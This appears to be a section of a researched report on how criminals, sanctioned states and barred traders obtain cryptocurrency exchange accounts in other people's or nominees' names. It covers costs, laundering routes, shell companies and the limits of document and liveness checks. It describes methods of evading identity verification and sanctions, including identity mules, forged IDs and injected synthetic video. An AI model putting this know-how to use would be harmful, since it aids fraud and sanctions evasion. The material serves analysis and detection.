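The most expensive account in the 2023 price index was a Kraken account at $1,170. At that price, 144 accounts would cost about $168,000. The accounts received about $2.94 billion in deposits in the busiest year, or roughly $20 million each, so the purchase price would be about 0.006% of the deposits. At Resistant AI's rough average of $300 per account, all 144 would cost about $43,000.

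The flow is inflated, though, because the group cycled money through its own accounts. Two of the 22 accounts, for example, sent funds to outside addresses that eventually paid them into 38 other accounts in the group. A dollar that took this trip counts as at least two dollars of deposits, and nobody has published a figure with the repeats removed. A more cautious comparison uses money that certainly wasn't counted twice:

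| Compared with | Amount | 144 accounts at $1,170 each, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits in the busiest year | $2.94 billion | 0.006% |
| Money seized | $225 million | 0.07% |
| Victims' identified losses | $19 million | 0.9% |

Even on the least favourable comparison, the accounts would have cost less than 1% of the money. For a group at this scale, a rise in the price of verified accounts from $300 to $1,170 would barely matter. Network fees were in the same range. Prosecutors estimate that the group paid $25,000 to $125,000 in fees for more than 25,000 transfers between the OKX accounts and the seized addresses.

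Renting on commission would cost far more. The Brazilian owners in KELA's research typically get 10% to 20% of the money that passes through their bank accounts. At 10%, the owner of an account that moved $20 million would get $2 million, while the flat fee of up to R$500 a week comes to at most about $5,200 a year. A group that moves this much money therefore has good reason to buy accounts outright, pay a flat fee or use people who can't demand a share.

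The seizure was by far the group's largest cost, over 1,300 times what the accounts would have cost at the highest price.

### How the money was caught, and who gets it

Tether, the company that issues USDT, was working with OKX when it reported to the US Secret Service in November 2023 that about $250 million in scam proceeds had passed through certain OKX accounts. By then the network had handled an average of more than $8 million a day for a year. It is unclear from the complaint when either company first became suspicious.

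That same month, Philippine police planned a raid on the Manila call centre but called it off on site before they went in. One of the seven addresses had received more than $155 million since December 2022. Its first outgoing payment came on 15 November 2023, around the time of the planned raid.

About five days later, the Secret Service asked Tether to freeze the seven addresses. The money had already left OKX for wallets that the group controlled with its own keys, so closing the 144 accounts would not have stopped the group from moving it. Tether could freeze the money because the company manages the software that runs USDT.

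A magistrate judge approved the seizure in May 2025, and prosecutors filed the forfeiture complaint in June. Prosecutors wrote that their main aim was to recover assets that might compensate victims, and a Secret Service official told CNN's Lyngaas that the government would return as much as possible.

Two lawyers had already approached the government for clients who claimed the money in five of the addresses. Over about six months, the first failed to provide basic facts such as the client company's full name, then stopped representing it. The second said the client was an online gambling company. If true, that would be another explanation for some of the money, but the law firm had supplied no evidence of a lawful source when prosecutors filed the complaint.

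In October 2025 a law firm, The Crypto Lawyers (2025), announced that it had filed claims for more than a hundred of the victims, who wanted over $70 million back. If those claims are accurate, the complaint's figure of $19 million was far too low.

The government opposed at least some victims in what appears to be the same case. ICIJ quotes a filing in which government lawyers argued that although scammers may have deceived the victims into paying, "those transfers were made voluntarily nonetheless". Victims were still fighting for the money by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Crypto Scam Victims Won $225M Seizure* (2026). Hindustan Times' *They Lost Their Money to Scammers* (2026) reported that returning the money had proved harder than seizing it. No final judgment has been reported.

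Smaller cases can end sooner. In the same court, Judge Amir Ali ordered the forfeiture of about $2.5 million from similar scams, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Approximately $2.5 Million of Cryptocurrency*. The money apparently came from just two Binance accounts, since a 2024 complaint from the department concerns a seizure of the same size.

### How typical is this network?

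ICIJ's *The Coin Laundry* reports that the Cambodian group Huione sent more than $408 million to customer accounts at Binance, a large exchange, between July 2024 and July 2025, or about $1.1 million a day. Huione also sent at least $226 million to customer accounts at OKX, another large exchange, in five months of 2025, well over a year after the 144-account network became inactive. Some of these transfers came after US authorities named Huione a "primary money laundering concern" in May 2025.

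These figures cover a wider area than the forfeiture case but provide less information about the accounts. ICIJ's tracing stopped at the exchanges, so some recipients may have used accounts in their own names. Some of the payments may also have been legitimate, because Huione was a financial business with many kinds of customers. The $408 million is therefore not an estimate of what passes through bought or rented accounts.

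Scam groups can also hire a launderer on the Chinese-language platforms described in the previous section. In September 2026, American authorities moved against a Chinese-run marketplace of this type and restrained $52 million in a single day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). A scam group that hires a launderer may never see the exchange accounts its money goes through.

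The OKX network could have been a service like this. Its victims had used at least four fake trading platforms with different names, and users of two of these paid into the same first address. This pattern could have come from one group running several brands or from a launderer with several clients. If it was a launderer, the same 144 accounts served more than one scam, and the number of scam groups is a poor guide to how many accounts they need.

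Launderers do not always need a verified account. ICIJ also found cash desks and courier services in cities including Hong Kong, London and Toronto that exchange large sums of cryptocurrency for cash without asking who the customer is.

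## How do sanctioned states and barred traders use other people's accounts?

The scam network at OKX left money in its accounts for only minutes, so losing any one of them did it little harm. The loss would be more serious for a government under sanctions, which may need to receive money every month for years, or for a trader, who has to keep a balance at the exchange.

### North Korea's stolen coins

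In mid-2018, an employee of a cryptocurrency exchange unknowingly downloaded malware while emailing a "potential client". North Korean hackers used the malware to steal about $234 million in seven cryptocurrencies, according to a forfeiture complaint that the U.S. Department of Justice filed in March 2020.

The thieves took nearly 10,800 bitcoin, among other coins. An exchange would probably have noticed a deposit that large and could have frozen it, so they fed the coins in gradually. They used "peel chains", in which a large sum moves from address to address and a small amount splits off at each step, often into an exchange. A program made the transfers, sometimes several in the same minute. More than 10,500 of the bitcoin went into accounts at exchanges, mainly four of them.

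One account took in about 5,600 bitcoin, worth nearly $40 million, in eight weeks. It also received almost all the stolen dogecoin and XRP, which the thieves swapped for bitcoin before they withdrew the money.

They had registered this account with an email address hacked from a South Korean engineering company. To pass the identity check, they sent a picture of an Asian man holding a South Korean identity card. For another account at the same exchange, they sent a picture of a white man holding a German identity card. Both men wore the same white T-shirt with black writing because the forgers had put different faces on the same body.

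A third altered picture, with an Australian passport, went to a different exchange. Staff there weren't satisfied and asked for a video call, which the account holder refused. If the account had been rented rather than opened with a forged identity, its named owner could have joined the call.

The thieves used false identities to convert the coins, but prosecutors say two Chinese traders, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, used their own exchange accounts to turn the coins into ordinary money for a fee. Tian's account at one Chinese bank received about $34.5 million from an exchange, and Li's accounts at nine banks received about $32.8 million. Real names may have been more practical at this stage because the money had to end up in bank accounts.

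Investigators traced the coins on the blockchain and compared them with other records. They followed some logins back to North Korea, even though the hackers had disguised their internet connections. The hackers had spent $22.43 of the stolen bitcoin on email service for Celas, a fake company whose trading software contained malware. That payment helped connect the theft to a wider hacking campaign.

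The complaint also covers a theft of about $48.5 million in ether from a South Korean exchange in November 2019. About 5 ether, worth roughly $700 at the time, went into an account in the name of a supposed South Korean. Within two hours, the account's controller had swapped some of it for bitcoin and withdrawn it.

According to a later opinion published by Justia, a court has since ordered the forfeiture of the property in this case, which totaled 145 accounts. The original complaint listed 113, but many of those were blockchain addresses, so neither number is a count of exchange accounts.

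The same launderers allegedly handled the proceeds of another hack in September 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice says the hacker stole nearly $2.5 million from an American company and passed it through more than 100 accounts at one exchange. That is less than $25,000 per account, compared with about $20 million per account in the OKX scam network. If the hacker had bought the accounts at $300 each, they would have cost more than 1% of the stolen money. The price of accounts matters more when a theft is spread across so many of them, but it is still a small expense.

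### North Korean wages

North Korea also earns money from IT workers who take remote jobs under false names. In June 2025, US prosecutors sought the forfeiture of more than $7.74 million they linked to this work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against Over $7.74M Laundered*, employers often paid the workers in stablecoins, and the workers allegedly sent the money home through a series of transfers, some of which used accounts held under fictitious identities.

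TRM Labs, a firm that sells blockchain analysis, summarises the complaint in *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $7.7 Million in Cryptocurrency*. Investigators traced more than 84 exchange accounts to the network. Two belonged in practice to Kim Sang Man, the head of an IT company under North Korea's defence ministry, who allegedly opened them with forged Russian documents.

A wallet controlled by Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean bank representative in Dubai, received more than $24 million between August 2021 and March 2023, or about $1.2 million a month. Most of it came from Kim's accounts. Because wages kept arriving, the network needed accounts that lasted or a steady supply of new ones, whereas a thief can abandon an account after converting the stolen coins.

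Running many identities for years also left more evidence. According to TRM Labs, the network used the same devices for several identities, and it logged in to accounts of supposedly Russian holders from devices set to the Korean language.

The identities in these cases were mostly forged, so the cases are weak evidence that North Korea buys accounts from willing sellers. However, real people do help with the job fraud, some knowingly and others unknowingly, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

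### Iran's accounts at Binance

The Iranian cases involve far more money. In January 2025, a Binance account registered to a 79-year-old man in China began sending USDT to an outside wallet. It eventually sent $439 million, more than 20 times what the average account in the OKX network received.

Binance's investigators traced most of it to a group of wallets they called Entity A, according to internal documents seen by Schwartz and Weiss for *Inside the Binance accounts* (2026). Entity A sent some of its money to Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange and to wallets linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's military.

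An account in the name of a 38-year-old Chinese woman had sent nearly $200 million towards the same wallets in late 2024. The two accounts probably used the same device. They also shared a device with a business connected to Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payments company that did back-office work for Binance.

This is good evidence that at least one of the two named owners wasn't the controller, but it doesn't show how the controller got the accounts. The owners could have sold the accounts or rented them out, or they could have been relatives or employees who let someone else log in. Schwartz and Weiss could not reach either owner, and Binance declined to comment on the shared devices.

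Binance's compliance staff flagged the man's account only after an agency in the Seychelles asked about terrorism financing in August 2025. The exchange blocked the account the next month and closed it in January 2026.

Schwartz and Weiss (2026) write in *Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence* that at least five Binance investigators lost their jobs after reporting on the Iranian transfers. Binance denies firing anyone for raising the issue and says an internal review found no evidence that it had broken sanctions law.

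The two sides also count different things. Binance's investigators concluded that Binance customers had sent $1.7 billion that reached Entity A. Binance told Congress that it had only $110,000 in direct transactions with four major Iranian exchanges in a year. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) quotes that figure in a letter disputing the company's account. Both figures could be right, because the larger one includes money that passed through intermediaries outside Binance.

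Binance also says its exposure to illicit wallets fell by nearly 97% between January 2024 and July 2025, according to a summary on the website of MEXC, another exchange. But a measure like this can include only wallets already identified as illicit. Entity A's wallets were previously unidentified, and Binance says none of the wallets were under sanctions at the time, so the transfers didn't trigger alerts.

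In September 2026, the US Justice Department said that companies had used Binance to send $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*). That sum may overlap with the investigators' $1.7 billion.

### A sister, a partner and a director

Binance's compliance staff also investigated accounts connected to Babak Zanjani, an Iranian businessman who has described his work as "antisanction operations". According to a Wall Street Journal investigation that draws on their reports, republished by To Vima in 2026, Zanjani's network made about $850 million in transactions over two years, mostly through a corporate account registered to the Dubai subsidiary of his cryptocurrency firm, Zedcex. That total counts both deposits and withdrawals, so probably about half as much money passed through.

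Zanjani's sister and romantic partner held at least three more accounts, one of them for a diamond business, and the subsidiary's director had another. The same devices accessed all five accounts in the network. People this close to a controller are less likely than a paid stranger to reclaim an account and keep the money, but investigators can connect them to one another more easily.

Binance's systems detected in late 2024 that someone was using the corporate account from Tehran. The account stayed open for more than a year afterward and triggered a dozen more alerts. Binance called the Journal's information inaccurate and said it had not permitted transactions with anyone who was under sanctions at the time. A spokesperson for Zanjani denied that he had used any exchange to launder money or evade sanctions.

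Timing matters to Binance's defence because the United States lifted its earlier sanctions on Zanjani in 2016 and imposed new ones only in January 2026. Between those dates, a search for his name on the American list would presumably have found nothing, even if he had opened an account himself. The stronger warning sign was that someone was using the account from Iran, which opening the account in a relative's name does not hide.

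Money can move between Iran and Binance without anyone borrowing an identity. The Block's *Iran-linked exchange sent $676 million to Binance wallets in alleged sanctions-evasion operation* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation of Shelbit, an unlicensed exchange in Dubai that dealt with Iran's central bank. At least $676 million went from Shelbit-linked addresses to Binance wallets after May 2024. Binance says that it investigated and froze accounts associated with Shelbit's users, and that Shelbit itself never had an account there. Some of those users may have had Binance accounts in their own names.

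### Russians after the restrictions

Exchanges began restricting Russian customers after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Binance committed to leaving Russia. Restrictions like these give people a reason to look for an account in a foreigner's name. CoinDesk had already found verified accounts being traded on Russian-language forums in 2021. It is unclear how many new buyers the restrictions created.

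Some Russians may not have needed another person's account because exchanges were slow to remove them. Former Binance compliance employees told the Journal that the company seemed reluctant to drop Russian clients despite its promise to leave Russia.

Binance's investigators also found payments to crew members of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil in defiance of sanctions. They recommended banning the sailors, but Binance reportedly refused, according to a letter to the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Sailors whose accounts stayed open had no reason to buy others, but a ban might have led some of them to look for accounts in other names.

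### People who only want to trade

Many of the people exchanges turn away have no connection to a crime or a sanctioned government. China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, some offshore exchanges refuse American customers, and Binance bans users in Iran. A person in any of these countries may want to invest wages or savings, and may borrow an account from a relative abroad or buy one from a stranger.

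This part of the market is legally grey because the money can be legitimate even though the identity is false. Using someone else's account almost certainly breaks the exchange's rules, but whether it also breaks the law depends on the country and on what the user told the exchange. Brazil's new offence of renting out an account, for example, concerns illicit funds, so it doesn't obviously cover someone investing a salary. It is harder to defend sending an exchange another person's passport.

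Iran shows how an ID requirement can create demand for other people's accounts. In 2020 Nobitex, the country's largest exchange, told customers that Binance was "the best option" for buying cryptocurrency because it caused them fewer problems. Binance did not yet require ID. Once it did, people in Iran needed either a document it would accept or somebody else's account.

TRM Labs estimates that Iranians made more than $10 billion in cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, according to the Journal. That total includes transactions by civilians as well as people working for the state, and much of it did not involve verified accounts.

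A barred customer can also hide their location without borrowing an identity. They may pass KYC with a genuine document and use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. Binance's investigators found two accounts whose owners had apparently used their own names. The owners had supplied identity documents from Dominica and Iraq that listed Iran as their place of birth.

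For the same reason, the much-quoted figure of 2,000 Iran-linked accounts at Binance is not necessarily a count of bought or rented accounts. The Journal reported that Binance's compliance staff had found the accounts. According to MEXC's summary, Binance denied the claim and connected it to its continuing efforts to detect customers who use VPNs. The Senate subcommittee later asked Binance whether it had ever declined to act on accounts that people in Iran were using through VPNs or "drop accounts", its term for verified accounts that people buy, steal or share.

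A barred trader who uses someone else's account takes a bigger personal risk than most launderers. The money has to stay in the account while the trader waits for prices to move, which gives the named owner more time to take it. If that happens, the trader can't complain to the exchange or the police without admitting to using a false identity.

Without the trader knowing, the dealer may also have used the same documents to open accounts for criminals. An exchange that discovers this may freeze every account opened with them, including the one that holds the trader's savings.

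Americans also risk trading with users in sanctioned countries, because they can't choose who takes the other side of their trades. By 2023, Binance's American customers had made more than $898 million in transactions with Iranian users, according to US authorities. The authorities treated this as a sanctions violation by Binance, but a customer who had traded under another person's name would find it hard to plead innocence.

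The presence of ordinary traders also helps dealers recruit people to lend their accounts. The claim that a borrower "just wants to trade" is believable, and the lender has little chance of finding out whether it is true.

### Alameda's frozen billion

Professional traders can end up in the same position. Alameda Research was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the exchange FTX. Its former chief executive, Caroline Ellison, testified at his fraud trial in October 2023 that the Chinese government had frozen the firm's accounts at OKX and Huobi during a money-laundering investigation. Fortune (2023) reported that the accounts held about $1 billion, a substantial part of Alameda's trading capital.

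Alameda hired a lawyer to negotiate, but several months of talks produced nothing. It could still trade in its OKX account but not withdraw from it, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried used prostitutes in bid to unfreeze funds, says Caroline Ellison*. The firm therefore tried to move the money out through trades.

Ellison testified that Alameda created several OKX accounts "using the IDs of different people who I believe were Thai prostitutes" (Fortune, 2023). Alameda's frozen account would deliberately lose money in trades with the new accounts. If it overpaid one of them by $1,000, Alameda could then try to withdraw that $1,000 from the new account.

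Ellison was describing an operation at her own firm, but she qualified her account with "I believe." Protos reports that she learned where the documents came from through Ryan Salame, an FTX executive, so her evidence about the named owners was second-hand. It is unclear whether those people agreed to lend their identities or were paid.

The plan apparently failed, because Alameda still had about $1 billion stuck when, according to Ellison, it turned to bribing Chinese officials with $150 million. The trades may have moved some money before then, but no amount has been made public.

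OKX could see both sides of every trade, so it was well placed to notice the same few new accounts winning repeatedly. Other traders could also have taken the generous prices meant for those accounts. Either would help explain the failure, but Ellison's quoted testimony doesn't establish the cause.

Prosecutors had left the bribery charge for a later trial. According to Molly White's newsletter, the judge told jurors to consider the alleged bribe only as evidence of how much Ellison and Bankman-Fried trusted each other. Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction therefore doesn't establish that the bribe took place.

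### What each user needs from an account

| User | Purpose of the account | How long it is useful | Main loss if the exchange closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers | Convert stolen coins and withdraw them | Hours to weeks | Coins still inside |
| North Korean IT workers | Pass on regular earnings | Months or years | A route for future wages |
| Iranian networks | Move very large sums repeatedly | Months or years | A high-volume channel |
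| Barred traders | Hold a balance and trade | As long as they want to invest | Their savings |
| Alameda | Receive trading profits and withdraw them | Until the frozen money is out | That escape route |

A cheap bought account, or even a forged one, can be enough for someone who needs to make a quick transfer, because they can replace it before the exchange asks many questions. An account meant for long-term use is harder to replace, especially once it has handled hundreds of millions of dollars, because a new account that suddenly moves that much is more conspicuous. Whoever controls a long-term account therefore has good reason to pay for a cooperative owner or use someone from their own circle.

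The relationship with the owner matters even more when the account is used for trading, because the balance has to stay in it. A barred trader may be safer with a cousin's account than with a stranger's, provided that the cousin is honest and keeps answering the exchange's questions.

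## How do nominee directors and shell companies get exchange accounts?

A controller who needs an account to last for years can put it in a company's name instead of a person's. If the controller also owns the company, no stranger can reclaim the account and keep the balance. The company's director might try, because the exchange has the director's documents on file, but the company can appoint a new director and keep the account. Babak Zanjani's network, for example, relied mostly on a corporate account.

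### What a company account offers

Companies can often move more money than individuals. CoinEx's *How to Complete Enterprise Verification* lists daily withdrawal limits of $1 million for verified individuals and $5 million for companies. The gap is wider at Paxos, another cryptocurrency firm, whose *Daily Deposit & Withdrawal Limits* lists defaults of $1 million for individuals and $50 million for institutions. But some individuals can match a company. According to Kraken's *Deposit and withdrawal limits by verification status*, a standard personal account can withdraw $500,000 a day in cryptocurrency, and one with higher limits $10 million or more.

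These limits would hardly have affected the scam network at OKX, whose 144 accounts each took in an average of about $56,000 a day in their busiest year. They matter more to someone who wants to send large sums through a single account. Binance also offers larger corporate clients loans of $1 million to $10 million, according to its announcement carried by AAP, an Australian news agency.

A company account also suits a group, because a company's staff are supposed to share it, whereas Binance forbids customers to share a personal account. Logins by several people can therefore be normal on a company account, though they look suspicious on a personal one. Binance's *Introduction to Entity Verification Delegate Account* (2025) also explains how a company can have someone else complete its verification without giving that person the main login.

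Many companies trade through software, using API keys, which are credentials that let a program operate an account. Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale. Kraken allows up to 16 keys on an ordinary verified account and 25 on a personal account with higher limits, and suggests a business account for clients who need more.

### What the exchange asks for

Kraken's *How to get verified for a Business account* asks for much the same company documents as Binance, plus recent proof of where the business operates, such as a lease or utility bill. Kraken also asks for identity documents from everyone who will have access to the account, and its *Register of Directors* adds former directors who served while the account was open.

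Some kinds of business also have to fill in a money-laundering questionnaire. According to Kraken's *Business accounts FAQ*, the exchange typically verifies a person in under 30 minutes, but a company should expect to wait five business days, or at least two weeks when the exchange is busy.

All this can expose a company that doesn't exist, like the one in Resistant AI's test purchase, but it is much less effective against a real company with a hidden controller.

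### When is a nominee lawful?

Nominee directors are often legal. An investor may appoint someone to look after its interests on a company's board, and a corporate group may make an employee the director of a subsidiary. Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, so foreign owners commonly hire a local resident. If the company tells the exchange whose instructions the director follows, the exchange can check that person against sanctions lists.

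If the company leaves its controller off the form, the same director, under the same contract, helps to conceal them. In both cases the exchange sees a real person with a genuine passport.

### Hired chief executives

Some stand-ins pose as a project's chief executive rather than just lending a name. The top rate CertiK found for this in 2022 was $500 a week, which would come to $26,000 a year. That is nearly 90 times Resistant AI's rough average price for an account, so hiring such a stand-in makes sense only when a lot of money is at stake.

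A 2023 follow-up, CertiK's *KYC Actors are Ramping Up Their Game*, sorts stand-ins by skill. About a quarter only sold their identities, more than half were secondary team members who pretended to run the project, and fewer than a fifth were professionals with acting or marketing experience.

One project presented CertiK with two leaders who had concealed their past as actors. One of them, a Russian living in Moscow, said an American had hired him a year earlier and was the real founder. CertiK found several felony records that matched the description and refused to give the project its badge of approval. An anonymous "project contributor" then sent aggressive messages demanding that CertiK accept the two representatives and stop looking into the founder.

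CertiK can count only the stand-ins it caught, so the most convincing ones are probably underrepresented. It also sells the background checks that exposed these two. Those checks were meant to reassure investors rather than to vet people opening exchange accounts. Still, the man in Moscow was a real person, so a liveness check would have given no grounds to reject him. CertiK caught him by researching his past, which costs far more than checking a passport.

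### A director nobody could find

The director of Zanjani's two British companies, by contrast, may not have existed. OCCRP, an international network of crime reporters, investigated Elizabeth Newman, who supposedly ran both companies, in *The Cat and the Stock-Footage CEO*.

According to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, Zedxion Exchange was founded in London in May 2021. Five months later it appointed as director Babak Morteza, whose details match Zanjani's. Newman took over on 10 August 2022. Within days, a second company, Zedcex Exchange, appeared at the same mass-registration address, with Newman as its director and "person with significant control", the British term for a beneficial owner.

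The reporters searched for months without finding anyone who matched her. Iran International says they found no passport records or migration history for her. The "Elizabeth" in a promotional video was a model from stock footage.

Companies House, the British company register, has since moved to strike off Zedxion for information that was "misleading, false or deceptive", according to *United Kingdom* (2026), a note by the law firm Duane Morris. OCCRP understands this to concern the identity of the shareholder and controller. But the notice refers to an application for incorporation, and Zedxion applied more than a year before Newman's appointment. The notice therefore doesn't establish whether she exists, although the failure to find any trace of her is strong evidence that she doesn't.

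Both companies told Companies House that they were dormant, but TRM Labs' *How Two UK-registered Companies Moved Over a Billion in Stablecoins* estimates that they moved about $1 billion connected to the IRGC, or 56% of their total. That implies a total of less than $2 billion, while the US Treasury says Zedcex alone has processed more than $94 billion. The Treasury's figure may include self-reported trading volume, since the exchanges claimed to handle billions of dollars a day.

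Nobody has shown that anyone used Newman's name to open an account at another exchange. The Binance account belonged to Zedcex's Dubai subsidiary, which had its own director.

### Ninety businesses at one address

In 2024, 76 currency dealers, eight money transfer businesses and six cryptocurrency exchanges listed 422 Richards Street in Vancouver as their address. Reporters from the Investigative Journalism Foundation and CTV found a pudding shop, a massage clinic and a co-working space there, but none of the 90 businesses. The co-working company said it had dealt with 28 of them and that the others owed it money.

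Sharing an address is common and often innocent. In February 2024, about two fifths of Canada's active money services businesses were in the same building as at least one other. But the country's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, had revoked 160 registrations since 2022, and 110 of those businesses used seven addresses.

Xeltox Enterprises, a payment firm, was one of the companies at Richards Street. *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks* (Krebs, 2024) reported that at least 56 exchanges aimed at Russian speakers processed transactions through it. FINTRAC fined Xeltox about C$177 million in October 2025, the largest penalty in Canadian history. According to DLA Piper (2025), the company had a single owner from Uzbekistan and no premises or employees in Canada.

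In March 2026 FINTRAC revoked another 23 registrations. Mackin's *Federal crypto crackdown targets B.C. companies with foreign directors* reports that eleven of the companies were in British Columbia and mostly had foreign directors. One at Richards Street had a succession of directors from Cyprus. They could have been nominees, but foreigners can also own and run a Canadian business, and FINTRAC didn't give its reasons. It reversed one of the revocations in April, according to *Mackin's Midweek Musings*.

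### Exchanges inside exchanges

The Russian-language exchanges that used Xeltox were "nested", meaning they served their own customers through accounts at another company, the host. Nesting is legal. A new exchange may have too few customers to trade with one another, so it sends their orders to a bigger exchange. The host verifies the smaller exchange as a corporate client and doesn't have to vet that client's customers.

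In one case described by ICIJ, a Dutch model lost about $1.5 million to a fake investment adviser in 2022. An analytics firm traced the money to an address at Huobi, a large exchange now called HTX. The victim's lawyer, Marius Hupkes, asked HTX who owned the address, but it answered only in November 2023, after a Dutch judge threatened it with a fine of up to $2.1 million. The owner was another exchange, Kyrrex, registered in St. Vincent and the Grenadines.

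Hupkes then had to go back to court to make Kyrrex identify its customers. Once he supplied the transaction codes, Kyrrex began sending names within hours. It eventually named 29 customers and froze their accounts, which were already empty. One had given an address in both Geneva and Tirana. Another had used a French name and a town that doesn't exist. Reporters found a salon owner with that name who had once fallen for a cryptocurrency scam, so someone may have stolen her identity. Hupkes believes the account holders were mules.

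A trail can stop at the host exchange, as it did at HTX, because the host may have no identity documents or login history for a nested exchange's customers. Suppose a hundred of those customers are each due one bitcoin. All the coins can arrive at a single address that the host has assigned to the nested exchange. The host adds 100 bitcoin to one corporate balance, and only the nested exchange's private ledger records how much belongs to each customer.

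Kyrrex rejects the label "nested". Its lawyer told ACAMS that Kyrrex runs its own trading and custody systems and that HTX only provides liquidity (*Court Filings, Blockchain Data Tie 'Nested' Exchange to Crypto Scams*, 2025). However, its legal team had told Hupkes in 2023 that it pooled customers' coins in accounts at several exchanges, including Huobi.

About 103,000 bitcoin, worth €9.6 billion, passed through the address between February 2022 and July 2025. Dozens of victims reported losing nearly $6.5 million, less than 0.1% of that total, to fraudsters who sent part of the money there. Kyrrex's co-founder Mykhailo Romanenko may be right that stolen coins were a small part of its business, but the reported losses include only crimes that a victim noticed and traced.

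A host can choose to check its clients' customers. Binance has a system for partner companies that restricts deposits and trading in a customer's sub-account until that customer passes KYC. The check works only if the partner admits that it is trading for other people.

### Which rules would catch them?

FATF sets the global standard in its Recommendation 24, which it tightened in 2022. It expects countries to have accurate information about who owns companies. Countries can license nominees, ban them or require them to disclose whom they act for. By FATF's definition, a nominee director is never the beneficial owner. But when a financial firm can't identify an owner, FATF's rules require it to identify the company's senior manager instead, and that could be the nominee.

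Britain has required new company directors to verify their identities before acting since 18 November 2025, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). Existing directors had to do so during a 12-month transition. The check would have made it much harder to appoint an invented director such as Elizabeth Newman in 2022. Her two companies had until 19 May 2026 to comply, but by then the United States had sanctioned both of them and journalists had exposed her.

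The first three convictions under the rules, in September 2026, were of real people. Two had verified their identities late, and the third had let one of them continue as a director. Their fines ranged from £80 to £307. An invented director can't appear in court, but the company can't file its annual confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity, so it falls behind on its filings and risks being struck off.

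Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* uses those late filings to estimate how many directors may be fake. The software company started with 52,397 companies that were overdue on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year earlier. By 19 September, 33,675 of them were still overdue and had at least one director with no sign of having verified their identity. That is about 1% of all the companies Shareflo examined. But a quarter of the 52,397 had filed within those 18 days, which suggests that many of the rest are just late too.

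A real person who takes instructions from someone else passes the British check. The law also requires a company to register whoever really controls it, but the register depends on the company to name that person.

The United States has moved in the other direction. Its Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, including the people behind any nominees. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

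From July 2027, new EU rules will require nominee directors to tell the company whom they act for, and the company to report this to a central register. A nominee who stays silent will be breaking the law, but the authorities will still have to find out that the nominee is acting for someone else.

| Rule | Invented director | Real director who hides a controller |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Depends on how well each country checks its register | Countries must act against misuse, but disclosure depends on the nominee's honesty |
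| UK identity verification | Should catch | Misses |
| US ownership reporting since March 2025 | Doesn't cover companies formed in the US | Doesn't cover companies formed in the US |
| EU rules from July 2027 | Depends on how well each country checks its register | Makes silence an offence, but relies on the nominee to speak |

National registers are also little help with companies formed in other countries. Kyrrex registered in St. Vincent when the country had no law for cryptocurrency businesses. Its sole director there was Romanenko, one of its founders, so HTX could have confirmed the director's identity without learning anything about the customers behind the account.

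## How do exchanges detect an account run by someone other than its owner?

Identity checks and company registers can establish that a person exists. To find out whether that person runs the account, an exchange has to combine what it learned at sign-up with evidence from later logins, deposits and withdrawals. Exchanges are most likely to catch fabricated identities during sign-up. People who lend their own passports and faces usually pass those checks, so exchanges are more likely to catch them later.

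### Checking the document

The exchange first examines the identity document for signs of forgery and can compare the details with official records. An invented person may fail the comparison because no government has a record of them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online government services, also require a search of death records, which helps catch people using a dead person's identity.

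Document checks make a lot of mistakes. NIST allows document-checking software to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. That limit comes from a US Department of Homeland Security test of 12 systems, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The results varied by phone and by the state that issued the ID.

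The department tested seven more systems in 2025, and none met its targets for both stopping forgeries and accepting genuine documents. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met the first target and only one other met the second. The genuine documents in the test came from just two US states, whereas an international exchange has to recognise passports from all over the world.

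A better document check would do nothing about a bought account whose seller used a genuine passport.

### Live faces and synthetic video

The exchange next compares the customer's face with the document and runs a liveness check. NIST says face-matching software should accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person no more than once in 100. Fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts should get past the liveness check.

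Homeland Security tested face matching too, with 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Five of the 16 systems met all the department's goals (Mobile ID World, *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*), and ten met the lower minimum standard (Biometric Update, *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). In a separate test of 18 liveness technologies, the best let no attacks through (Biometric Update, *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*).

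That liveness test covered fakes presented to a camera, such as a photo or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and inserts a recorded or synthetic video into the data sent to the exchange. NIST considers all remote identity checks vulnerable to this in some way, including video calls with a trained employee. A liveness check makes the attack harder because the fake video has to pass it, but NIST warns that it won't stop every attack. NIST also requires companies to look for signs that a video didn't come from a real camera and to examine it for manipulation.

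FinCEN (2024) warned that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made by generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Financial firms often discovered the fake identities when they re-examined the sign-up documents. Sometimes an image search found the customer's photo in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Firms caught other fakes only after the account's behaviour seemed suspicious. An exchange that keeps its sign-up images can therefore test them again as its software improves.

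These checks don't catch an identity mule who appears on camera with their own passport, because the face and the document are both real. Mules charge so little that better deepfake detection may simply lead dealers to hire more of them.

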